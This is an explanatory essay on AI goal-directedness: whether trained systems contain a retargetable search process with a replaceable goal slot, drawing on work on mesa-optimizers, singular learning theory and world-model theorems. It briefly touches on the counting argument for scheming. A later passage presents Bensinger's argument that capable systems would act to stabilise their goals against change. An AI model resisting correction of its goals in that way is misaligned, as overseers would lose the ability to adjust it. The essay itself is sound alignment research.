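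More recent systems train one policy that takes the weights as an input. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) describes agents that train without any rewards and can then act almost optimally for a large class of reward functions, with no further learning or planning. To set a goal, an engineer uses linear regression to fit the reward function to the agent's learned features, then feeds in the resulting weights. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the resulting policy is guaranteed to be optimal when the reward is a weighted sum of those features. No weights could make the animal at the fork look for the warmest room, because warmth isn't one of its features. Barreto and others showed in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) that some weaker guarantees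 hold even for tasks outside this range.

*Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) lists successor features and world models combined with planning algorithms as ways to build agents that can take on new goals without retraining. In a familiar environment, the two kinds of agent could switch goals equally well. An investigator could tell them apart by changing the environment as well as the goal, for instance by blocking a path and seeing whether the agent immediately finds a way around.

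*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* made a similar comparison in people. Participants learned which sequences of states led to which rewards, and then either the rewards or the connections between states changed. They adjusted better to new rewards than to new connections, as we would expect if they relied on stored predictions. But they also adjusted partly to new connections, which stored predictions alone would not allow. People's ability to take on new goals, the main inspiration for the hypothesis, may therefore depend partly on stored predictions as well as on search.

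### Clean and messy goals

In *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, Carlsmith calls the two ends of this scale clean and messy. A system's goal-directedness is clean if its cognition divides neatly into a goal and an engine that pursues it. It is messy if the system pursues its goals through a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that different situations set off, which makes it hard to say which parts are final goals and which are subgoals, abilities or beliefs. By the intervention test, a clean system has a small part that accepts many goals with little loss of competence, while any edit large enough to change a messy system's goal would probably damage something else.

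Carlsmith says he isn't fully clear on the distinction himself. One difficulty is that even the cleanest system consists of small computations that don't look goal-directed on their own, so a system can seem clean or messy depending on how closely we look.

He puts humans somewhere in the middle. People can take on unfamiliar tasks, as Benito did, but a person may not want a cookie until they walk past the jar and find themselves reaching for one. They may also follow a rule such as "honesty is the best policy" without calculating whether honesty serves their other goals.

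Another of his examples shows how a messy system can lose competence when its goal changes. Two equally able people apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob wants to earn money for animal charities because he cares deeply about animals. Fred doesn't care about animals or money, but loves doing the work efficiently. Carlsmith thinks Fred would probably be better at the job, because horror and pity would distract Bob and make him handle the animals less forcefully. Bob has taken on the goal of doing the job well, but his compassion still affects what he notices and how he acts. Carlsmith acknowledges that many people do work well for purely instrumental reasons, such as spies in governments they despise.

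Carlsmith also relates messiness to being "sphex-ish", after the digger wasp *Sphex*, which is known for repeating a routine when it no longer makes sense. A sphex-ish system seems to pursue a goal but relies on brittle rules that stop serving the goal when circumstances change slightly. He regards this as a matter of degree too. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, adapts to many situations in ways that help it win but is brittle in others.

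The examples above suggest that a system can be messy without being sphex-ish, or sphex-ish without being messy, although Carlsmith calls the two properties "closely akin". The chess program isn't very sphex-ish, because it pursues victory flexibly from almost any position, but nobody can give it a new goal with a small edit. The animal at the fork has a clean slot, but it keeps walking down the wrong corridor after someone reroutes it. How robustly a system pursues its current goal is therefore poor evidence of how easily it could pursue another.

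### Goals as an observer's description

All of this assumes there is a fact about what goal a system has. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, when we try, we measure how well a formal model fits a system, and several models may fit equally well. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing intentions to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior.

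One of their arguments is about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, anything that relieves hunger, or cheese now but not tomorrow. Each description fits its behavior, and further experiments can always raise further distinctions. Looking inside the mouse may not help, because different mechanisms can produce the same pursuit. Part of the goal may also lie outside the mouse, which might represent only "something yellow" and still, in its environment, be looking for cheese.

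To show that goals are hard to infer from a system's internals, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained another classifier to identify a network's task from its raw weights, and it did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that goals have no unique signature in the weights, though they acknowledge that their choice of classifier may explain the result.

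This experiment is weak evidence against goal slots. The small networks only sorted data points into two classes, which is nothing like an agent pursuing an outcome. The classifier also had to find a pattern shared by hundreds of separately trained networks, whereas the intervention test only requires finding a part that redirects one particular system. Whether changing that part sends the mouse to a different corner is as objective as any other experimental result.

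The argument about descriptions is harder to answer, and it limits what an intervention can establish. If editing a part sends the mouse to a yellow sponge, we know that the part controls where the mouse goes, but not whether its old setting meant "cheese" or "yellow thing". Similarly, nobody could tell whether the agent in the red-door mazes was looking for doors or for red things. More interventions can rule out more descriptions, but an investigator could still find a working goal slot and misread its contents.

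Researchers have responded by combining observations of behavior with measurements of a system's internal states. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to navigate to a goal square on a grid. They also trained probes, small classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map, including the goal's approximate position, and some of the moves the model was about to make.

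The internal evidence is useful because behavior alone can be ambiguous. Arghal and colleagues point out that an agent may miss its goal because it lacks ability, and that an agent with a different goal may behave well when this serves its purposes. In some of their grids they placed a key that opened nothing. The model still reached the goal 98.9% of the time, but it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. This could be a second, weaker goal or a habit learned from text about games in which keys are useful. Finding the goal's position with a probe doesn't show that the model steers by it either, because a network can contain information that it doesn't use. To test this, researchers have to change the position stored in the network and see whether the model heads for the new square.

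## The argument that training on many tasks favors one shared search process

The main theoretical reason to expect a shared search process is that it would be compact. Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that compactness favors mesa-optimizers in general, and Wentworth extended the argument in 2022 to search with a replaceable target. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Training poses a wide variety of problems, and a system has to do well on most of them.
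2. Among systems that do equally well, training favors compact ones, which take less information to specify.
3. One search process plus a world model takes less information to specify than a separate policy for each problem.
4. Training therefore tends to find the shared search process.

Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer "a highly-compressed version of whatever policy it ends up implementing", because training only has to specify how to find good actions, not the actions themselves. They think a mesa-optimizer could arise even without much variety in the training tasks. If a network trains on a single, long enough maze, storing every turn takes more space than storing a general method, so strong pressure for compactness could produce a solver for all mazes. But the task must have some structure, since a network learning random labels would gain little from compression.

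Wentworth puts more weight on variety. A system that faces many problems needs to be general, and he expects that generality to come from "a smaller number of more general pieces". He also argues that search calls itself on subproblems, which is a separate reason to expect a replaceable target.

### How many tasks make sharing worthwhile

We can put the third step into numbers. Suppose a system has to handle T tasks. If it has a separate policy for each, and each policy takes p bits to specify, the total is T·p bits. If it has one shared process instead, it needs C bits for the search process and the world model, plus g bits to specify the goal of each task, which makes C + T·g. The shared process is smaller once

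T > C / (p − g)

If, for illustration, C is 100 million bits, p is 1 million and g is 1,000, the break-even point is about 100 tasks.

| Tasks | Separate policies (million bits) | Shared process (million bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100.01 |
| 100 | 100 | 100.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 101 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 110 |

The shared process is wasteful when there are few tasks, but its advantage grows quickly after the break-even point. If the real figures were anything like these, training on thousands of tasks would strongly favor a shared process.

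However, p is hard to estimate because policies overlap. A robot that can already make tea needs to learn very little more to make coffee, so the relevant p is what each new policy adds to the ones before it. If overlap reduces p to 10,000 bits, the break-even point rises to about 11,000 tasks. If p falls as low as g, there is no break-even point.

Hubinger and colleagues have a second version of the argument, which is about where the work of optimizing gets done. Training has P bits of optimization to spend, each of which halves the options that remain. It can spend them on tuning the system's responses to each of N kinds of situation, or on building a system that does x bits of optimizing for itself in whatever situation it meets. If building such a system costs f(x), each situation gets

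(P − f(x)) / N + x

The tuning has to be divided among all N situations, but the system can apply its own x bits in full to each one. Suppose, again for illustration, that P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². With 10 situations, the best choice of x is 5, which raises the total per situation only from 1,000 bits to 1,002.5. With 1,000 situations, the best choice is to put all 10,000 bits into the system's own optimizing, which raises the total per situation from 10 bits to 100.

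Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The most important one here is that every situation requires a completely different policy. If tuning for one situation also helps in others, dividing P by N understates what tuning can do, and counting p in full overstates what separate policies require.

### A shared policy that does not search

Both calculations compare search with separate policies, but a system can also use one set of parameters for many goals without searching. Goal-conditioned policies, such as the networks that Schaul and colleagues trained, do this. If such a policy takes A bits, its total is A + T·g. Search has the same T·g term, so it has the smaller total only if C is smaller than A. Adding tasks favors search only if A has to grow with the number of tasks and C does not.

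The grid from the A* example illustrates when that happens. A system that stores the best first move from every square to every other square can always reach its destination by looking up the next move after each step. The 5×5 grid has 420 such pairs of squares, and a move in one of four directions takes 2 bits, so the table takes 840 bits. The map takes only 25 bits, one for each square. But if a compact A* program takes 500 characters, or 4,000 bits, the program and the map together are almost five times as long as the table.

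On a 100×100 grid with 2,000 squares walled off at random, the table has about 64 million entries and takes 128 million bits. The A* program doesn't get any longer, and the map takes 10,000 bits, so search needs only 14,000 bits.

A learned policy could be far more compact than a table, but if it always takes a shortest route, it can't be much more compact than the map, because its moves reveal where the walls are. To check whether a square is a wall, we can send the policy from the square on its left to the square on its right, and see whether it goes straight through or around. Its parameters must therefore contain most of the information in the map, which is several thousand bits. Search is already fairly close to that minimum, so no other method could be much shorter.

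This is a better argument for search than the comparison with separate policies, but it depends on the maze being irregular and on the policy being exactly right for every pair of squares. In an open field, "move towards the target" is much shorter than A* and a map, and works perfectly. In a city with a regular street plan, a similar rule would do nearly as well as search. The argument is also based only on the length of a program, not its running time, which matters a lot for a network with a fixed number of steps. Nobody knows whether the tasks that AI systems train on are more like the random maze or the open field, so compactness alone doesn't show that search would beat a shared policy that doesn't search.

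### Why training would favor compact solutions

Ordinary training doesn't explicitly reward a network for being compact, except perhaps through a small penalty on large parameters. Wentworth expects compactness anyway, arguing that a policy that uses fewer parameters leaves more of them free to vary, so more settings of the network produce that policy and training is more likely to find one of them.

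The effect can be very large. Suppose each parameter can take 256 values, and one policy requires exact values for 100 parameters while another requires them for 110, with the remaining parameters free to take any value. The first policy then occurs in 256¹⁰ (roughly a trillion trillion) times as many settings of the network as the second. If training picked at random among the settings that do well, it would almost never pick the second.

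Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, makes this precise for parameters that vary continuously. Its central approximation, for a region of parameter space around some solution, is

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss (error) per example at the best point in the region, and log is the natural logarithm. The learning coefficient λ measures how many parameters effectively matter near that point. F is the free energy. If we start with a probability distribution over all parameter settings and update it on the n examples by Bayes' rule, regions with lower F get more of the probability.

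In a simple statistical model, where every parameter makes a difference, λ is half the number of parameters. In a neural network it can be much lower, because many changes to the parameters leave the outputs unchanged. For example, in a model with two parameters and a loss of w₁² + w₂², both parameters matter and λ is 1. If the loss is just w₁², the second parameter has no effect and λ is ½. If both parameters range from −1 to 1, the settings with a loss below 0.0001 form a disc of radius 0.01 in the first case, with an area of about 0.0003. In the second case they form a strip 0.02 wide and 2 long, with an area of 0.04, over a hundred times as large.

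The formula also shows that a better fit can outweigh compactness. Suppose a shared process has a λ of 1,000 and a collection of separate policies has a λ of 5,000. With a million examples, log n is 13.8, so the shared process has an advantage of about 55,000 in the second term and wins if the two fit equally well. If the separate policies have a loss that is lower by 0.06 per example, however, they gain 60,000 in the first term and win instead. With ten million examples, a difference of 0.0065 is enough. Because n grows much faster than log n, the more data there is, the closer two solutions must be in performance for compactness to decide between them. A compact search process could therefore lose if it did slightly worse, perhaps because the network had too few steps to run it properly.

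Two more gaps separate this theory from the conclusion about search. First, the formula describes Bayesian updating, while gradient descent follows a single path downhill from its starting point. Hubinger and colleagues warn that much of an optimization algorithm might have to be in place before it improved performance at all. In that case, training might never enter the region, even if the region were very large.

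The other is that λ depends on the network, not on how short the equivalent computer program would be. A* is a short program largely because its loop lets a few lines run thousands of times. A network without loops needs a separate set of parameters for each pass, so 50 passes could take 50 times as many parameters as one. Recurrent networks avoid this by reusing the same parameters at every step, and Hubinger and colleagues expect them to be more likely to produce mesa-optimizers.

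They also point out that deep learning lacks a pressure that shaped human brains. Evolution selects DNA, which must encode the brain indirectly, in far less space than a list of its connections would take. Gradient descent sets every parameter directly, so it doesn't face that pressure to compress. This difference may partly explain why people can plan for arbitrary goals. If so, the human example is a weaker precedent for neural networks than it seems.

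### The disagreement between Belrose and Wentworth

Wentworth brought singular learning theory into the debate in 2024, in his reply to the essay by Belrose and Pope. The essay had compared the counting argument for scheming with a similar argument that neural networks should overfit, doing well on the training data and badly on anything else. Of the functions that fit the training data, far more fail on new data than generalize, yet trained networks usually generalize. Belrose and Pope concluded that counting possibilities is a bad way to predict what training finds.

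Wentworth agreed that a common version of the counting argument fails, but he thought another version worked. He argued that networks generalize because compact solutions take up more of parameter space. He also claimed that goal slots should emerge for the same reason, so he was treating general-purpose search as a special case of compression.

Belrose replied that the compression argument seemed "pretty confused / clearly wrong". She asked why search would count as compact by the standards that determine what networks learn. To the extent that the idea made sense to her, she thought networks were either "actively biased away from search" or biased only towards harmless kinds of it.

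Wentworth conceded that a formal compression argument was not yet possible. He thought producing one would be about as hard as solving agent foundations, the field that tries to work out mathematically what an agent is. Another participant asked whether singular learning theory supports general-purpose search at all, and how it would support a goal slot.

Singular learning theory gives a reason to expect solutions with a low λ, but it contains nothing about search. Someone would have to show separately that search has a lower λ than the alternatives. Belrose didn't show the reverse either. Researchers could make progress by building networks that solve the same task with and without search, and estimating λ for each. Until someone does, the theory supports the second step of the argument but not the third.

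### What capable agents must know about the world

One part of the shared process, the world model, has firmer support. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment. By "world model" they mean an estimate of the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, for every a, s and s′. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that the term is still ambiguous and that people also apply it to video generators and learned simulators.

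They assume an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions, and rules that don't change over time. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. It is a goal-conditioned policy that always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as cleaning the kitchen and then returning to the charger, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal with up to n subgoals in a row, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, for example, the agent must be at least 90% as likely to succeed as a perfect agent.

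The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and watching its first move. Suppose a lever opens a door with probability 0.3, and an investigator wants to learn this probability from the agent. The investigator asks the agent to go left or right and then pull the lever ten times. If it goes left, it succeeds if the door opens at most r times. If it goes right, it succeeds if the door opens more than r times. The agent can't influence the lever, so it can only pick the more likely outcome. When r is 2, the chance of more than two openings is 62%, and a perfect agent goes right. When r is 3, the chance of at most three openings is 65%, and it goes left. The investigator can infer from this switch that the door typically opens three times in ten pulls, so the probability is near 0.3. More pulls make the estimate more precise, and the investigator can repeat the procedure for every state,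 action and outcome without looking inside the agent.

An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which adds to the error. If P is the true probability, Richens and colleagues show that the estimate is off by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the lever, with δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.07 when n = 101 and about 0.007 when n = 10,001. Even an agent that often fails must therefore contain an accurate model if it can pursue long enough sequences of subgoals. The bound is much less informative about rare events. For an outcome with a probability of 0.001, the agent with n = 101 could be wrong by almost 0.005, so it might not have learned that the outcome is possible.

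The theorem requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that depend only on the next state while its choices place no limits on the probabilities. Such an agent only has to know which action is best for each goal, not how likely the action is to work.

They tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

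The variety of goals is essential. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that an optimal policy for a single reward function contains n log m bits of information about the environment, where n here is the number of states and m the number of actions. For an environment the size of the one Richens and colleagues used, that is 46 bits, while a full description could need up to 1,900 separate probabilities. An agent with one fixed objective can therefore behave optimally while knowing very little about its environment. This agrees with the first step of the compression argument, that varied problems create the need for general machinery.

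### Extensions in 2026

Several papers have since relaxed the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half. The method fails at one half because an agent that flips a coin between the two branches always gets at least half the best possible chance of success. Cifuentes also showed that simpler goals, with only two alternatives each, are enough, and that the error then shrinks faster, in proportion to (log n)/n.

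In the extension to environments that the agent can see only partly or not at all, Cifuentes shows that an agent can do as well as possible on the test goals by making the right first move and then moving at random. It has unlimited time, so it will eventually reach the right state often enough. The agent has to know the odds to make that first move, but it doesn't have to plan a route. Cifuentes notes that the result might no longer hold if the agent were penalized for taking longer.

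Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, relaxed the requirement from doing well on every test goal to doing well on average. For one choice of an adjustable constant, the average error is at most about 1.7/√n + 1.5δ, where δ is now the average shortfall. With n = 10,000 and an average shortfall of 2%, the bound is about 0.05. Most of that comes from the shortfall term, which longer goals don't reduce.

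Nayebi concludes more generally that tasks force an agent to keep only the distinctions they test. When the tests fall into separate groups, for instance, the agent's memory must keep what each group requires. Nayebi calls this "informational modularity", but it concerns what the memory contains, and a network could store all of it in one tangled set of parameters. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) similarly finds that a narrower range of goals guarantees only a partial world model, covering the actions relevant to those goals. It also finds that a partial model can make search much faster, so a system that searches may have reason not to model everything.

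### From a world model to search

The world-model theorem changes the earlier calculation. If any sufficiently general agent must contain a world model, then so must a shared policy that doesn't search. Both C and A then include the world model, and the comparison depends on what else each system needs.

Training on many tasks may favor search. In the 100×100 maze, the map took 10,000 of the 14,000 bits, so a system that already had the map would need only 4,000 more bits to find a route between any two squares. Richens and colleagues make a related point, that an accurate world model is enough in principle to work out a good policy for any well-defined objective without further experience.

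But the theorem doesn't show that the agent's model is in a form that a search process could use. An investigator could work out where the maze's walls are from the table of first moves by asking for enough routes, yet no part of the table predicts what happens after a move. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent that meets all their conditions could still respond to every goal with learned habits.

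The theorem also gives no reason to expect a goal slot, because Richens and colleagues include a goal input in their definition of an agent. A system trained on a single fixed objective has no such input, and nothing in the theorem suggests it would develop one.

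## The argument from subproblems, and what it says about the final goal

Wentworth's second argument for a replaceable target begins with subproblems and doesn't depend on training with many tasks. Hard problems break into subproblems, each a search problem with its own target. A process that accepts any target can solve them all by calling itself, a technique known as recursion, while a process with one built-in target would need extra machinery for each. Wentworth concludes that recursion favors a retargetable process over a "hardcoded optimizer", because a system that already has a retargetable process can encode recursion much more compactly.

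His example is a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle. A route-finding program can look for routes to intermediate cities, such as Sacramento and Portland, and then join them up. If it also splits the stretch to Sacramento at Fresno, there are three levels of calls:

```
Level 1   Los Angeles to Seattle          target: Seattle
Level 2     Los Angeles to Sacramento     target: Sacramento
Level 3       Los Angeles to Fresno       target: Fresno
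Level 3       Fresno to Sacramento        target: Sacramento
Level 2     Sacramento to Portland        target: Portland
Level 2     Portland to Seattle           target: Seattle
```

The same code runs six times with four different targets. Once a stretch is simple enough to read off the map, the program makes no further calls and returns the result to the level above.

Splitting a problem like this can save a lot of work. Suppose a route passes 20 junctions with three roads to choose from at each. Trying every combination means checking 3²⁰ routes, or about 3.5 billion. If the program is given a town halfway along a good route, it can search for each half separately, which means checking 2 × 3¹⁰ shorter routes, or about 118,000. Splitting each half again brings the total down to 4 × 3⁵, or 972. These figures leave out the work of finding good towns to aim for, which may be most of the difficulty.

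Recursion also extends the compactness argument to systems with narrow training. That argument relied on there being many tasks to make a shared process worthwhile, but one long task can contain hundreds of subproblems, each with a different target, and many of them will be new to the system. Thane Ruthenis pointed out in the comments that agents in the real world often face circumstances for which they can't have memorized a response, and Wentworth agreed that his post should have included this.

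### Recursion with a fixed target

However, a process with a fixed target can also call itself. A program could plan the first leg from Los Angeles to Bakersfield, then call itself to plan the rest of the trip from Bakersfield to Seattle, and so on. The starting point changes with every call, but the target is always Seattle. Similarly, a chess engine searches the rest of the game after each move it considers, still looking for a win.

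The recursion argument therefore supports a replaceable target only for problems where it helps to aim at something other than the final target. The savings in the example came entirely from aiming at towns along the way. A program that took one junction at a time and always aimed for Seattle could still face all 3.5 billion routes, unless it had a good heuristic or some other shortcut. People and many planning programs use intermediate targets, but how much a trained network would gain from them depends on its tasks.

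The argument also depends on the network's architecture. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Vendrov agreed that recursion creates a stronger bias towards algorithms like A*, but only in recurrent networks. A transformer has no loop within a forward pass, so it would need a separate copy of the search for each level of recursion. A language model that writes out its reasoning does have a loop, because it reads its own text back in.

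Recursion also requires memory. While the route-finder works on the stretch to Fresno, it has to store Sacramento and Seattle somewhere so that it can continue the trip afterwards. Ordinary programs keep such pending targets in a list called a stack. If a network had one place for the target of its current search, that place would hold a subgoal most of the time, and the outer targets would be stored elsewhere. An investigator who found "Fresno" there would have located the current search's target, but would know very little about the car's final destination.

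### Shah's two architectures

Wentworth and Rohin Shah settled part of their disagreement under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* by distinguishing inner targets from outer ones. Shah described two kinds of system that Wentworth might have in mind. In the first, search is a subroutine. The rest of the system chooses a useful subgoal, turns it into a formal problem, passes it to the subroutine and carries out the resulting plan. In the second, the whole system is a search. Its weights contain a simplified model of the world, a set of high-level actions and a single goal function. It repeatedly plans towards that goal and takes the first action of the plan.

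Shah saw a problem with each. If the whole system is a search, it only ever has one goal, so he expected training to fill it with shortcuts for that goal instead of keeping it general. If search is only a subroutine, most of the work of aligning the system is in aligning the part that formulates the subgoals, and he wasn't sure retargeting the search would help with that. Wentworth replied that he had roughly the second case in mind, except that much of the subgoal formulation would happen inside the search, as when the route-finder picks Sacramento.

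This surprised Shah, who had thought they were discussing a system that is itself a search. He didn't consider a system with a search subroutine to be a mesa-optimizer, because he couldn't see what its objective would be. Some part of such a system, or of a person, decides from moment to moment where to point the search. Wentworth seemed to be proposing to replace that part with a fixed concept, such as "human values". Shah asked why, if the system would still work well after this, gradient descent hadn't already done the same with a fixed concept of reward.

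Wentworth answered that he wanted to retarget only the "outermost call", the top-level search that isn't a subproblem of any other. In the example of the drive north, this would mean replacing Seattle with Denver at level 1 and letting the program choose the intermediate cities as before.

Shah then accepted that a learned program could plausibly have this architecture, and he saw no very strong reason why retargeting it would fail. One of his original objections was that a model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. He agreed that this didn't clearly apply to a search that works through subproblems, and said that recursion was the main thing he had overlooked. But he expected more problems to appear once someone filled in the details. For instance, he didn't know where the system's concepts would be located, and anyone retargeting the system has to express the new target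 in those concepts. He still didn't expect real systems to work this way.

Wentworth's answer explains why the inner targets have to change, but Shah asked about the outermost target, which training may well have fixed. If training stored that target as a constant that the search reads like any other target, the constant is a goal slot, and someone could overwrite it. Training could instead build the goal into the way the system divides up problems, which would leave no slot to overwrite. Or training might never fix the outermost target, because a part that picks different targets in different circumstances gets better results than any constant would. Removing that part would then make the system less competent.

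Shah also doubted that someone with full access to an adult's brain could easily retarget that person's search. Wentworth thought the retargeting would basically work, though the result would be unlike a normal human.

### Where the outermost target comes from

A driver asks a route-finder for a route to Seattle. If the driver is going there to visit a sister, the trip is a subproblem of a larger plan, and the visit may be part of something else. At some point this chain has to reach a target that no search produced. We can't infer from the recursive use of search where that target came from or how long it will last. The recursion suggests that the system has a place where it constantly replaces one subgoal with another, which is some evidence for a separable target, but it doesn't show that the system stores a lasting final goal there or anywhere else.

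The outermost target has at least four possible sources: a constant in the weights, an instruction in the current input, the combined effect of many preferences that depend on the situation, or no single source. These possibilities differ most clearly when a system encounters something new. Suppose an AI system has learned to run a tomato greenhouse, using search to plan the watering and heating, and the owner then replaces the tomatoes with orchids.

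If the outermost target is a constant, such as "grow as many tomatoes as possible", the system will use the new situation to pursue it. It might order tomato seeds and stop heating the orchids. In *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (2022), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist described an extreme version, a mind that keeps learning but whose goal is frozen in "a sort of protected memory region" that its thinking can't change. A child who loves spaceships at eight might love astronautical engineering at eighteen and theoretical physics at thirty. If the goal were frozen at eight, the thirty-year-old would use adult abilities to pursue a child's idea of a spaceship. Nostalgebraist thinks neither people nor most trained models work this way. The exceptions are systems like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, where engineers deliberately put a network inside a search, and even these play well without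 the search.

A constant can still lead to flexible behavior. A commenter, Darcey, imagined a system with the fixed goal of making paperclips that has to learn from people what a paperclip is. If people started clipping thicker stacks of paper, it would make bigger clips, and if they started using the word for something else, it would make that instead. Likewise, a greenhouse system with the constant "grow whatever the owner wants" would switch to orchids if the owner wanted them, without any change to its constant.

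That system would be hard to tell apart from one that takes its outermost target from an instruction, since both would look after the orchids if the owner wrote and asked them to. But if the owner forgot to write, the system with the constant would still have a reason to find out what the owner wanted, while the other would have no target for the orchids unless it had learned a default.

If many preferences jointly determine the target, the outcome is harder to predict. Training on tomatoes might have left the greenhouse system with preferences for moist soil, green leaves and low fuel bills, each mattering more in some conditions than in others. The orchids would activate some of these preferences, and the resulting target might suit the orchids or lead the system to overwater them. Quintin Pope defended a view like this in the discussion *why assume agis will optimize for fixed goals*.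 He thinks a learning system's values are closer to a continuous distribution than to a list, depend strongly on the situation, and change as the system meets new situations.

Pope also described how such a system might acquire a new value. Someone who believes in being nice and not stealing has to decide which charity to support and finds that these rules don't help. The person considers utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. Because utilitarianism also has implications for stealing, the person looks for cases where it conflicts with the older values, and then modifies it, restricts it to certain questions or gives it up. On this account, a system in a new situation may adopt a new target, but its existing values limit what that target can be.

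The last possibility is that several parts of the system start searches and nothing combines their targets. In the greenhouse, one part might start a search whenever the air is too humid and another whenever it is too cold. They worked well together for tomatoes because training adjusted them to each other, but with orchids, one might keep opening the vents while the other turned up the heating. Jacob Pfau suggested in the same discussion that an AI system built from many modules might develop an internal market for computing resources, and that it would not necessarily converge on one consistent set of preferences.

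Routine behavior is weak evidence about which of these possibilities is true. Another participant in the discussion, TekhneMakre, noted that even a mind whose goals keep shifting would pursue most of the subgoals that are useful for almost any purpose. The greenhouse system, for example, would try to keep the power on and the water running wherever its targets came from.

A mixture of preferences might not last, however. Rob Bensinger argued in *why assume agis will optimize for fixed goals* that unstable goals tend to become stable in capable systems. He imagines a woman who turns into a werewolf at every full moon and then wants very different things. Once the woman is strong enough, she will try to chain up the werewolf or cure herself. Or the two could agree to become a single agent with a compromise goal, which both would prefer to endlessly undoing each other's work. Pfau thought someone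 could coherently believe that the first AI systems to transform the world are unlikely to have a single final goal, but that sufficiently advanced ones would.

Bensinger's argument is separate from the argument about subproblems, and it applies only to systems that can foresee and influence changes to their own goals. It also doesn't show that the resulting goal would be in one place. In a comment on nostalgebraist's essay, interstice compared the issue to physics, where we can describe the same motion by Newton's laws, which apply from moment to moment, or as the path that minimizes a quantity called action. Similarly, a civilization of many minds that bargain with each other might behave as if it had one goal, even though no single mind in it has that goal.

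## Whether the shortcuts that make search fast depend on the goal

Even if a system keeps its outermost target in one replaceable place, replacing that target might leave the system too slow to be much use. Efficient search relies on heuristics, and if training tuned them to the old goal, they may not help with a new one and may even lead the search the wrong way. The 5×5 grid was a mild example: A* explored 15 squares on the way to its second target, three more than it had to.

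In a comment collected in *All of Mark Xu's Comments + Replies*, the alignment researcher Mark Xu made this objection using Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines. Stockfish searches a tree of possible moves, and that search could serve any goal. But its strength also depends on aids that are useful only for winning. Its evaluation function estimates who is likely to win from a position, so the engine doesn't have to search to the end of the game. In Stockfish 16, this function is a neural network trained on the evaluations of an earlier version, which relied on human chess heuristics. The engine can also consult endgame tables, which list the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left.

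Xu imagines retargeting Stockfish to maximize the largest number of pawns it ever has. Taken literally, this goal is trivial, because each side starts with eight pawns and can never gain one. But the objection also works for a goal such as keeping as many pawns as possible until move 40. The rules of chess and the tree search would carry over. The evaluation function would often give the wrong scores. For instance, it scores turning a pawn into a queen as an enormous gain, but under the new goal that move loses a pawn. The endgame tables would be useless, and someone would have to compute new ones.

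Some of the evaluation would still help, since a player with a queen and two rooks can protect pawns better than a player without them. How much it helps depends on the new goal, and even a goal that sounds very similar can make it unreliable. AlphaGo learned only to win, and when safely ahead it often gave away points near the end of a game and won by the smallest possible margin. An estimate of the chance of winning barely distinguishes a narrow win from a wide one, so it would be a poor guide to winning by as much as possible.

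Fairy-Stockfish, an engine that applies Stockfish's search to many variants of chess, is evidence that the search itself transfers well. Its developers claim a very high playing strength in almost all the variants it supports. However, programmers were free to adapt its evaluation to other games, and Xu's objection is about how much work that adaptation takes.

Xu expects that finding good heuristics for a new goal would probably require a separate learning process. Equally good ones might not exist. Assuming that they do requires something like the strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly that an agent with one goal could copy whatever works for an agent with another goal, to similar effect. *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* tries to make this precise with a measure called optimization power, which compares a system with policies drawn at random. If only one random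 policy in 1,024 does as well, the system has 10 bits of optimization power. The essay suggests drawing simple policies more often than complex ones, so that goals only complex policies achieve require more power. By this measure, a perfectly retargetable system would have as many bits for its new goal as for its old one, and a retargeted Stockfish would presumably have fewer.

### Heuristics that describe the environment

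Rohin Shah raised a similar problem in the discussion under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Anyone who changes the goal of an A* search has to change the heuristic too, and he expected more powerful systems to need heuristics even more specialized than today's. He also thought that much of a system's skill might come from which plans it considers.

For example, suppose the quality of a system's plans follows a bell curve. On average, the best of ten plans is about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical plan, and the best of a million is about 4.9 better. If changing the goal makes the typical plan 4 standard deviations worse, the best of a million plans for the new goal will usually be worse than the best of ten was for the old one.

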